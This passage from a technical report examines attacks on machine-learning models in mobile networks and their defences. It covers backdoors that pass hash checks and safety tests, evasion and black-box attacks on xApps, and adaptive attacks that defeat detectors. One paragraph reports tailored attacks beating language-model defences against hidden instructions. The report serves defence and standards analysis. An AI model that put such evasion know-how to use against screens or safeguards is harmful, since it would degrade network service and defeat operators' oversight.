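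Attestation also works best on memory that doesn't change. The steering forecaster described earlier trains new parameters whenever it makes a prediction, so a copy stored in advance can't contain the right values. The operator can still attest such a model's program, but has to protect its parameters by checking the data they come from.

### Backdoors that a hash can't reveal

A matching hash or a valid signature shows that a model has not changed since the operator approved it. If the model learned a backdoor during training, the approved copy already contains it, and both checks will still pass.

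A backdoor in a neural network is also hard to find by inspection. A harmful program might contain a suspicious command, but a backdoor consists of ordinary parameters, and a value of 0.41 looks no more suspicious than 0.37. Testing every possible input is impractical. If a model reads six measurements that can each take 100 values, there are a trillion combinations, and checking them all at 0.15 milliseconds each would take almost five years. A model that reads ten such records in sequence has vastly more possible inputs.

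Detection methods therefore look for indirect signs. One approach searches for a small change that makes the model give the same output for many different inputs. If adding the same pattern to traffic reports always makes a load balancing model choose the same cell, the pattern may be a trigger. This approach works less well when the trigger is a rare combination of normal values, such as a particular load, number of phones and time of day.

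Another approach is pruning, which Losada and colleagues list among the ways to clean a finished model. Pruning removes parts of a neural network that may have learned the harmful behaviour, often those rarely active on genuine data. But the parts that handle a stadium crowd or a major outage are also rarely active, so the operator has to test the pruned model on such events before using it.

Passing safety tests doesn't prove that a model is clean. ETSI warns that attackers can poison models that write code for network designs and still have them appear to pass. An operator that buys a finished model should therefore ask for the training data, or at least a record of its sources, and compare the model's decisions with those of a model trained on data from another source. Two suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor, so if their models suddenly disagreed, engineers would know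 which input to investigate.

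## Can a model be trained to resist manipulation, and do the defences survive an attacker who knows them?

A model can match its signature, contain no backdoor and still give a wrong answer because someone has altered its input. Screening tries to stop such inputs before they reach the model. Another approach is to train the model so that small alterations don't change its answer. Both approaches look much better in tests where the attacker doesn't adapt to them.

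### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training searches for the parameters that give a model the lowest average loss on its training data. Loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every record in the most damaging way available:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

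Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training record, y for its correct answer and L for the loss. The attacker adds δ to the record, which changes its ith value by δᵢ, and no value can change by more than ε. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts θ to make that maximum loss as small as possible.

Suppose a model uses one measurement, signal quality, to decide whether a jammer is disturbing a link. Jammed links measure at most 8 dB and undisturbed ones at least 11 dB. Ordinary training might put the dividing line at 8.5 dB, which classifies every training record correctly. But an attacker who can add 1 dB could raise a jammed link from 8 to 9 dB, and the model would classify it as undisturbed. Adversarial training with ε = 1 moves the line to between 9 and 10 dB, where no change of 1 dB can cause an error. With ε = 2, any line allows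 some errors, because the attacker can raise a jammed link to 10 dB or lower an undisturbed one to 9 dB.

Real measurements usually overlap, so adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on genuine data. The best-known figures come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Madry and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same standard set of small pictures that Losada and colleagues used. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. At those rates, the adversarially trained model makes fewer mistakes overall than the standard model only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the inputs.

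Training also takes longer, because the program has to search for a damaging change to each record before it adjusts the parameters. For a neural network, this search can find only an approximate worst case, so an attacker who searches better may still succeed.

### Distillation and regularised training

Defensive distillation trains two models of the same design, one after the other. The first, called the teacher, learns from the correct answers. The second, the student, learns mainly from the teacher's probabilities, and the operator deploys the student. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how decisive the probabilities are:

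P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / [e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)]

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for answer i, and K is the number of possible answers. If a model scores "jammed" at 4 and "not jammed" at 0, the probability of "jammed" is 98% at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 20. Unlike plain labels, the softer probabilities show the student how close a record is to the dividing line.

Many attacks work by calculating which small change to a record would increase the loss most. Distillation obstructs this calculation because the student's loss barely responds to small changes in most records. But the dividing line between classes may stay in nearly the same place, and an attacker who finds it another way can still cross it.

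Tests on images had found that distillation, a defence against manipulated inputs, cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2017, however, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

Regularised training adds a penalty to the loss when a small alteration could change the model's choice. Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, used it for a model that scores possible actions, such as connecting a phone to a particular cell. For one set of signal measurements, the penalty is:

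penalty = max{ largest possible [Q(P*, a) − Q(P*, a*)], −c }

P* is any altered version of the measurements within the allowed limit. a* is the model's preferred action on the true measurements, and a is any other action. Q is the model's score for an action, and c is a safety margin. If the worst alteration gives the preferred cell a score of 8 and another cell 9, the penalty is 1. If the preferred cell still leads by 3 and c is 1, the penalty is at its minimum of −1, and widening the lead doesn't lower it further.

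This method can also make a model perform worse on genuine data. It penalises the model for changing its choice after a small change in the measurements, even when the change is real and another cell has become slightly better. How much worse the model performs depends on the weight given to the penalty during training.

### The first tests on xApps

Two studies from 2024 tried these defences on network models. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, used a radio testbed with one base station, one phone and a jammer. An xApp had to recognise jamming so that the base station could switch to a transmission method that tolerates it. One version of the xApp took spectrograms as input, which are pictures of a signal's strength by time and frequency. The other took 15 successive reports of signal quality, throughput,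 error rate and transmission scheme.

A malicious xApp with full knowledge of the models altered the data in the controller's database to hide the jamming. The table shows the models' accuracy at the largest change the researchers tried.

| Model's input | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Four measurements | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

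The attacks lowered the phone's throughput and raised its error rate. Distillation brought both back to roughly what they were without an attack. The student model has the same design as the undefended model, so it should take no longer to reach a decision.

Distillation also seems to have reduced accuracy on unaltered data only slightly. An attack rarely makes a model more accurate, so the distilled spectrogram model was probably right at least 96% of the time on such data, a loss of no more than about two percentage points. If it was 96% accurate on both altered and unaltered data, it would outperform the undefended model once attackers altered more than about 2% of the spectrograms.

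The result is limited evidence for the defence because the researchers tried only two standard attacks. They suggest that future work test others, including Carlini and Wagner's method, which had defeated distillation on images seven years earlier. The jammer was also powerful, which makes jammed signals easy to tell from undisturbed ones, so a weaker jammer would be a harder test.

In this study, adversarial training helped the spectrogram model very little and the other model somewhat. This may be due more to the set-up than to the method, because Chiejina and colleagues trained on alterations of a single size, ε = 0.02 on their scale, but tested alterations up to 0.1.

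Balakrishnan and colleagues studied a model that assigns phones to cells, in simulations with six cells and 50 phones. They measured the coverage rate, which is the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of phones exceed. Without an attack, the coverage rate was 54% higher with the model than with a rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

An attacker who could write directly to the model's inputs cut the coverage rate by about 48%, to 0.16 gigabits per second (Gbps). The simple rule achieved about 0.2 Gbps, so under attack the network would have done better without the model. The attacker needed to change each input by only about 6% of its maximum value.

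The researchers also simulated an attacker who disturbs the phones' signal measurements by radio, which reduced the coverage rate by up to 25%. With moderate interference, the reduction was about 13% if the attacker knew the model and 10% otherwise. Disturbing every phone would be difficult in practice, but strong interference with only ten of the 50 still reduced the coverage rate by 15%.

Both adversarial and regularised training recovered about 15% of the coverage rate under the radio attack. At the highest noise level, the regularised model kept its advantage, but the adversarially trained model did no better than the undefended one. The researchers didn't report results for either defence against the most harmful attack, which changes the model's inputs directly. For that threat, they suggest encrypting the telemetry and running the xApp in a protected area of the processor.

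The radio attack barely changed the network's total capacity, but it overloaded some cells and left others underused, so service got worse for the worst-served phones. An operator who monitors only total throughput could therefore miss both the attack and a failure of the defence.

In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues found similar harm to a model that allocates radio resources. In their evaluation, false signals lowered users' data rates by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 77.74%, and services that need very short delays were affected most. Together, the studies from this period established that evasion could seriously degrade several kinds of network model, but they provided much less evidence about determined attempts to defeat the defences.

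### Attackers without access to the model

In December 2025, Gajjar and colleagues published an attack that needs no queries to the model. The attacker has access to the controller's data and learns enough to prepare false data by watching the inputs the model receives and the decisions it makes, so a limit on queries wouldn't stop it. This is strong evidence against the earlier view of Sanon and colleagues, who rated no black-box method realistic for a mobile network, partly because an operator can detect and limit suspicious queries.

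The researchers first attacked two versions of an xApp that recognises interference on a radio testbed, one reading spectrograms and the other key performance measurements. After observing 350 decisions, the attacker reduced the spectrogram version's accuracy to as little as 37.3%, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. The attack needed only a slightly larger change to the input than a comparable attack with full knowledge of the model, so keeping a model secret offers little protection if an attacker can observe its decisions.

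The controller's short deadlines provided some protection. Calculating a separate alteration for each spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one method, which would let 64.5% of the spectrograms reach the xApp unaltered, and 4 seconds with another, which would let 87.5% through. The attacker avoided this delay by preparing one alteration in advance and using it on many inputs. The xApp then failed to recognise the interference, and the base station kept using an unsuitable transmission scheme. The phone's throughput fell and its error rate rose.

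The second target was an rApp that saves power by switching off cells. At each site, one cell provides basic coverage and others add capacity at busy times. The researchers trained and attacked the model on 40 days of load data from a real city network. The table shows how often altered data caused a wrong decision. The range in the middle column covers four attackers, each of which used a different method to learn from the model's decisions.

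| Size limit (ε) | Attacker without the model | Attacker with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6–12% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 16–25% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 23–58% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 50–70% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 64–90% | 95% |

Choosing a specific wrong decision was harder. At the largest size, attackers without the model got the decision they wanted in 32–69% of cases.

The high success rates at the bottom of the table required large alterations. If the loads run from 0 to 1, as model inputs often do, a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker report a cell at 90% load as being at 40%. Comparing the reported load with the number of connected phones could expose such a change. Changes within a limit of 0.05 would be much harder to notice, but about nine in ten attempts at that limit failed.

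The researchers used an emulator to measure the effect on the network. The attacker got two of six capacity cells switched off at a busy time. Users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, which couldn't handle the extra traffic, and download throughput dropped sharply. Even a low success rate could matter if the attacker can keep trying, because one wrong decision at a busy time affects everyone in the area.

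### How much the defences helped

Gajjar and colleagues then tested distillation and adversarial training. For the interference xApp, they measured how far, on average, the attacker had to move the data to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Distillation increased this distance by 0.05, and adversarial training increased it by 0.16, to 0.35. These figures imply that the undefended model failed at about 0.19 and the distilled one at about 0.24. The attack still succeeded against adversarial training, but it needed changes nearly twice as large as those that defeated the undefended model.

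This reverses the ranking that Chiejina and colleagues found. Gajjar and colleagues made adversarial training more likely to work by including alterations of seven sizes, up to the largest used in their attacks. The final training set contained 10,500 altered records and 1,500 genuine ones. Distillation did worse, probably because the attacker trained a copy of the model on its decisions. The copy had roughly the same decision boundaries as the distilled model, and the researchers believe this cancelled out the benefit of distillation, which hides how the model's loss responds to small changes in its input.

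Adversarial training again protected the power-saving rApp better than distillation overall. Distillation worked better against small input changes, but its effect against larger ones varied. In July 2026, slides on this work by Gajjar and colleagues still described both defences as beatable with larger changes.

The test may even overstate how well adversarial training works. The researchers created the altered training records with the same kind of copied model that the attacker used. A real operator wouldn't know how an attacker had built its copy, so it might train the model on alterations somewhat different from the attacker's.

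Forcing the attacker to make larger changes to the data is still useful, because a screen is more likely to detect them. If a screen flagged changes larger than 0.3 on the researchers' scale, an attacker could defeat the undefended or distilled model without being flagged, but not the adversarially trained one. Gajjar and colleagues didn't test adversarial training with a screen, but they suggest monitoring the shared data for anomalies as future work.

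### Defences that change during an attack

Two other projects aimed to combine defences. Alimohammadi and colleagues summarise one, RADAR, which cleans the inputs of an xApp that allocates radio resources and also uses retraining and distillation. They note that it protects only that xApp.

Kakani and colleagues' defence xApp, described earlier, responds during an attack. It screens for anomalies, consults several neural networks, and checks for signs that someone has optimised the input to mislead a model. Fooling several networks at once may be harder than fooling one.

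Their tests included Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Chiejina and colleagues had left for later. The defence restored most of the accuracy lost to this attack. It did better against the basic iterative method, a simpler attack that cut the target's accuracy from 92% to about 10%. The paper reports 93% with the defence, which is slightly above the accuracy without any attack, so this figure may measure how well the defence recognised the attack rather than how well the target performed its own task.

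The reported attacks were designed to mislead the original xApp. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to mislead the xApp and avoid the anomaly check at the same time. Good results against the reported attacks don't show how well the defence would work against that attacker.

### What happens when attackers target the detector

In another 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner took ten published methods for detecting manipulated images and designed attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together. None of the ten gave reliable protection, though some forced the attacker to make larger changes. Their developers had mistaken features of particular attacks for features of all manipulated images. Some methods also worked on simple handwritten digits but not on colour pictures, which shows that results from simple test data can be misleading.

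Later reviews found the same pattern in other defences. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making an attacker's calculations harder, as distillation does, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more, although many of the developers had tried to test their defences against attackers who knew how they worked.

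The lesson also applies to language models that read logs and customers' tickets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against hidden instructions and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

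In 2022, Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical reason to distrust impressive detection results. His paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes half as large.

Suppose a detector and a model together handle any change of up to 4 dB in a signal report. This means that the detector accepts every genuine report, and whenever it accepts an altered one, the model still gives the right answer. The proof uses them to build a classifier that works on reports altered by up to 2 dB:

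1. Take the altered report and consider every possible report within 2 dB of it.
2. Find one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the genuine report is within 2 dB and the detector accepts genuine reports.
3. Use the model's answer for the accepted report. That report is at most 2 dB from the altered one, which is at most 2 dB from the genuine one, so it is within 4 dB of the genuine report. The answer must therefore be correct.

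The search could take far too long to be practical, which is why the title says "nearly". But the proof is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Researchers have worked for years on robust image classifiers with limited success, so a paper that reports an almost perfect robust detector also implies a major advance in classification. Tramèr found that the claims for most of the published detectors he reviewed were implausible for this reason, which suggests that the tests behind them were too weak.

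### Which of these results apply to network measurements?

Tramèr's proof relies only on distances between inputs, so it applies to throughput or signal strength as well as to images. It shows that robust detection can't be much easier than robust classification, but it doesn't show that either has to be hard.

Image classification is hard to protect because the attacker can alter the whole picture, and the classifier has no second picture of the same scene to compare it with. In a mobile network, the controller can often check a cell's figures against reports from neighbouring cells and phones. If necessary, it can ignore the suspect cell's figures and still make a reasonable decision.

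Physics also limits the attacker, because a phone's throughput can't exceed what its signal quality and share of radio resources allow. The published attacks on xApps probably didn't fully face this limit. Chiejina and colleagues' formulas restrict how much each value can change but don't keep signal quality, throughput and error rate consistent with each other. Some of the altered records may have been physically impossible, and a simple consistency check might have rejected them. Attacking a network that runs such checks could therefore be harder than the published attacks were.

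An attacker who knows such consistency rules could search for false data that satisfies them. Having few measurements also offers little protection if the attacker can change them all. Chiejina and colleagues argue that network measurements give an attacker less room than spectrograms because they contain fewer values. But their second model read only 60 values, compared with more than 16,000 in a spectrogram, and its accuracy still fell to 3.7%.

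Whether the attacker controls every source that a check uses matters more than how much the attacker knows. In Al-Eryani's simulations, even an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network failed once the monitor had enough counters the attacker couldn't write to.

A cross-check with a tolerance still allows small exaggerations. Suppose the controller compares a cell's reported throughput with measurements from phone applications and accepts a difference of up to 10%. It would catch an attacker who exaggerates by 50%, but one who knows the tolerance can exaggerate by 9%, pass the check and, under the 5% steering rule, draw phones away from cells with similar throughput. The check never detects this informed attacker, but it limits the damage, because a 9% exaggeration can't draw phones away from a cell that is twice as good.

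### Have telecom screens faced an informed attacker?

The results for MARRS and the LSTM screen, the two screens for false measurements discussed earlier, don't show how either would perform against someone trying to evade it.

In *Rogue Cell*, the attacker trains a copy of the forecaster that steers phones and uses it to find false reports that attract phones. The paper doesn't describe the attacker training a similar copy of MARRS, the screen for false reports. The reported detection rate of 100% therefore applies to an attacker trying to fool the forecaster, not MARRS.

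An informed attacker would look for reports that raise the forecast and also give a low reconstruction error. A dishonest cell may be well placed to do this, because all the measurements that MARRS rebuilds for a cell may reach the controller through that cell. The main obstacle is the information from other cells, which the attacker can't control directly. But MARRS uses only a network-wide average of that information, which might not reveal a small false report about one location. Checking the cell's reports against those of the specific neighbours that lost phones to it would probably create a harder test to pass.

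The LSTM test involved even less adaptation, because Alimohammadi and colleagues amplified measurements by preset factors and didn't adjust the false values in response to the screen's scores. All six of a phone's measurements arrive in reports from the base station, so someone who controls that base station could keep them consistent with one another. An informed attacker would probably start with slow changes, the screen's acknowledged weak point.

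The black-box results suggest that keeping the screen secret wouldn't be enough. An xApp that can read both the measurements and the screen's flags could learn where the threshold lies, so the operator should prevent ordinary xApps from reading the flags. Even then, a dishonest cell could learn something about the threshold by exaggerating slightly more each day and noticing when phones stopped arriving.

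A better test would give the attacker the screen's design, parameters and threshold, but only the access a real attacker would have. A tester simulating a cell that sends false reports could change that cell's reports but not its neighbours'. The false data would have to obey the network's physical limits. The tester would also need enough time to try several approaches. If the screen retrains itself, the test should last through several rounds of retraining so that the tester can try poisoning it slowly.

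The test should measure both the detection rate and the harm an attacker can do without being flagged. In the *Rogue Cell* simulation, false reports brought the cell that sent them about six extra phones. If an attacker who knew about the screen could gain only half a phone, the screen would have removed most of the incentive to cheat, even if it never flagged an attack.

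## What do standards and laws require?

An operator whose models act on unscreened measurements probably isn't breaking any telecom standard. The standards have firm rules on who may send data and retrieve models, but mostly leave the detection of false data to operators and vendors. None appears to set a permitted false alarm rate. Laws can require protection against manipulation, but they cover only some models or describe the duty in general terms.

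Many documents from standards bodies aren't binding. 3GPP and ETSI publish technical specifications, which contain requirements, and technical reports, which contain studies and advice. Even a specification binds a company only if a law, regulator or contract requires the company to follow it. 3GPP's studies also use "shall" for proposed requirements, which can mislead readers.

### Poisoning in the radio network

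3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (TR 33.877, 2022) covers models in the radio network that save energy, balance load and manage handovers. The November 2022 draft states that an attacker who controls some of the data sources could disrupt such a model and cause poor service or an outage, but it lists only "N/A" under "potential security requirements".

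The draft leaves countermeasures to whoever builds the model, on the grounds that the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, which 3GPP doesn't standardise. It adds that an attacker wouldn't know the algorithm and might have no way to tell whether the attack had worked.

These arguments are weak. 3GPP does standardise the inputs, so it could require range checks or comparisons between neighbouring cells without knowing the algorithm. A dishonest cell can also tell whether its manipulation worked by counting the phones that arrive. The draft had no conclusions yet, so it shows the working group's thinking in late 2022, not a final decision.

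### Model storage and abnormal network functions

3GPP completed a second study, TR 33.738, in 2023. It covers the security of network automation, particularly the NWDAF, the core network's analytics function. The study examined six topics and recommended principles for binding rules on three of them.

| Topic | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Exchanging data with other operators when customers roam | Principles for rules |
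| Choosing participants in federated learning | Principles for rules |
| Storing and sharing models | Principles for rules |
| Detecting network functions that behave abnormally | No binding rules |
| Controlling the data used to recognise applications | No binding rules |
| Detecting cyberattacks | No binding rules |

The study treats the repository that stores the models as not fully trusted, and concludes that models should be encrypted there unless the repository and the function that trained them belong to the same system, vendor and security domain. A function needs an access token to get a model, and the training function determines which models each function may have. 3GPP then added the rules on model sharing and federated learning to its main security specification, TS 33.501, in Release 18.

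These rules are mainly about preventing theft. One proposal in the study gave each model two keys, one to encrypt it and one to detect changes, but the conclusions include only encryption. Some encryption methods, such as AES-GCM, also detect changes, which makes them a better choice for operators.

The problem of abnormal network functions, such as authenticated ones whose data have become corrupt, is closer to that of false data. Contributors proposed that the NWDAF collect security logs from other functions to look for such cases, but 3GPP did not take the idea further in Release 18.

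The proposal on cyberattacks was more detailed. The NWDAF would have collected reports of malformed messages, excessive requests and repeated authentication failures, then identified the suspected phones and indicated whether each case was an attack or a genuine error. According to the study's evaluation, the proposal included no evidence on precision, false positives or missed attacks, so an administrator might act on a wrong detection. The operator would have chosen the algorithm, and the error rates would have depended on that choice.

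The objection was reasonable, since requiring operators to run a bad detector could do more harm than good. But 3GPP could have asked for evidence and set a test. Instead, it neither required operators to detect attacks nor limited false alarms. Only the older rule remains, which allows but does not require the NWDAF to delete data from abnormal phones.

### What a certified analytics function has to prove

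3GPP also writes security tests for vendors' products. ETSI's *5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024) is the European edition of the Release 18 tests for the NWDAF. Its only functional requirement specific to the NWDAF is to mask personal data. The tester creates an account, retrieves analytics results and checks that they don't reveal a subscriber's permanent identifier.

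The general tests for all network functions also apply to the NWDAF. They include robustness tests of its interface, in which the tester sends malformed or unexpected messages to see whether the software handles them correctly. None of the tests specific to the NWDAF involves a correctly formatted message with a false throughput figure, so a product could pass them without being able to detect manipulated data.

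Later releases don't appear to change this. Release 19 extends federated learning to outside applications and expands the rules for managing models. 3GPP's *input to DraftCR Rel-19 TS 28.105 AIML management* is a late revision of those rules that corrected language that could have led to incorrect implementations, but it is not a security document. 3GPP's 6G work in Release 20 consists of studies, and the first binding 6G specifications are due in Release 21, so no binding 6G rule on manipulated inputs is due before then.

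### The O-RAN Alliance's list

In 2024, the O-RAN Alliance's security group added 39 threats against AI to its threat catalogue, which by then covered more than 160 threats, and used the additions to write new requirements, according to the alliance's 2025 update.

The catalogue is not binding, and the O-RAN Alliance has reclassified it from a specification to a report. Its entries on manipulated data cover altered training samples, wrong labels and tampering with live inputs. Another entry covers the feedback that a deployed model uses to improve. A cell could falsify this feedback by reporting better service than it provides.

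The requirements from 2024 include:

- protecting the integrity of models and controlling access to them
- obtaining data from secure sources and cleaning them
- preventing data poisoning
- adversarial training
- differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any single training record.

By February 2026, the O-RAN Alliance (2026) had expanded the list to include distillation, retraining, combinations of several models, explainable models, and measures to hide a model's energy use and response time.

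The Alliance's summary lists all of these under the heading "Mandatory Requirements", but Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network*, describing the same work, says that the Alliance "recommends" controls such as distillation and checks for model poisoning. An operator can't tell from a summary table which controls a product must have and which it should have, so a purchasing contract should cite the clauses of the specification.

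Even a mandatory item may be hard to enforce. For "data poisoning prevention", the summary doesn't specify how large an attack a product must stop or what share of false records it must catch. A vendor might claim compliance by restricting write access to the training database, which would do nothing about a cell that reports false figures. Distillation is on the list although attackers who adapt to it have repeatedly beaten it, so a product could meet the whole list and still fail against an attacker who knew its defences.

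Network elements must raise alarms for abnormal resource use and count signs of authentication and denial-of-service attacks. Apart from the E2 input validation described earlier, this is the closest thing to a duty to screen inputs, and it doesn't clearly cover a plausible but false measurement. The summary gives no permitted false alarm rate for these alarms.

### Who checks compliance?

Operators asked the Alliance for tests that independent laboratories could use to certify products. The Alliance has since set up an assurance programme with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Its plans for 2026 cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management system, but not the near-real-time controller, where a screen would probably sit.

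The first of these documents has been published. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* (2026) includes security requirements and test cases for the radio unit.

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of the O-RAN Alliance's requirements, with no assurance that they are accurate or complete. The Alliance had reached version 14.0 by February 2026, so a contract that cites the ETSI edition could leave out requirements added in several later versions, including some on AI.

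### ETSI's own documents

ETSI's June 2025 report on AI in telecoms lists possible attacks and remedies for individual uses, such as handover management and sorting customers' tickets. It is more specific about telecom models than most of the binding documents. But it is a technical report, so an operator can ignore it without breaching a standard. It is probably most useful as a checklist when an operator plans a new model.

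ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets requirements for AI systems in every industry. ETSI first issued them as a technical specification in April 2025 and made them a European Standard that December. Their 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement, including monitoring its behaviour after deployment. A separate technical report, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives accompanying advice.

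Following a European Standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. This one is too general to guide an operator in checking a throughput report. It would be more useful for showing a regulator or customer that the operator has a sound process for securing its models.

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, moved a recommendation on security requirements for AI systems towards approval in June, so a global standard may follow. ITU recommendations are also voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law.

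### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. Public mobile networks are part of that infrastructure, but not every model in them is a safety component.

Under the Act's definition, a safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people's health and safety, or property, when it fails. Recital 55, an explanatory passage, describes safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the system to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

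A model that detects dangerous overheating at an operator's data centre would fit this description well, but a steering model meant to improve download speeds probably wouldn't. An energy-saving model is harder to classify. If it wrongly switches off the only cell in a valley, people there may be unable to call an ambulance, which might satisfy the definition's second test even though the model's purpose is to save electricity. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding, so an operator with such a model should get legal advice.

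Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a screen that only looks for manipulated measurements shouldn't count as high-risk, even if the model it protects does.

### What Article 15 asks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. These three threats correspond closely to poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

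This is the closest these rules come to a legal duty to screen inputs, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for other defences, such as cross-checks against trusted measurements. The duty falls mainly on the provider, which can be the operator if it builds a model for its own use. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum false positive rate.

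The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether this includes a partner whose cell is allowed to send reports but sends false ones. The later wording on manipulated inputs applies regardless of who sent them, so a cautious provider would plan for dishonest partners as well as intruders.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A telecom safety component would normally fall under the earlier date.

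In the meantime, the NIS2 Directive, which member states write into national law, requires operators in the EU to manage risks to their networks and report significant incidents, whether or not AI is involved. A manipulated steering model could fall under NIS2 even if it would never count as high-risk under the AI Act.

### The United Kingdom's telecom duties

The UK regulates the security of the whole network rather than AI specifically. The Communications Act 2003, as amended by the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, requires providers of public networks to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises".

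"Security compromise" is a broad term that includes anything that harms a network's availability, performance or functionality, and any alteration of stored data without the permission of whoever holds them. An xApp that secretly changed throughput records in the controller's database would almost certainly cause a security compromise. A cell that sent false figures wouldn't be altering stored data, but it would still cause a compromise if those figures led to worse service. It is less clear whether the term would cover a partner that exaggerated its figures just enough to attract a few extra phones, with no measurable effect on users.

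More specific regulations from 2022 require providers to monitor access to the functions most important to the network's security, look for anomalous activity and keep records of that access for at least 13 months. This should help to catch someone who breaks into a controller, but the duty does not cover whether the measurements those functions receive are accurate.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the rules and can fine a provider up to 10% of its relevant turnover. It could therefore ask an operator why it chose not to screen a model's inputs. The operator might reasonably answer that an engineer reviews every decision, or that the model can cause little harm. Either answer would be harder to defend for a model that can switch off cells within minutes based on another company's reports.
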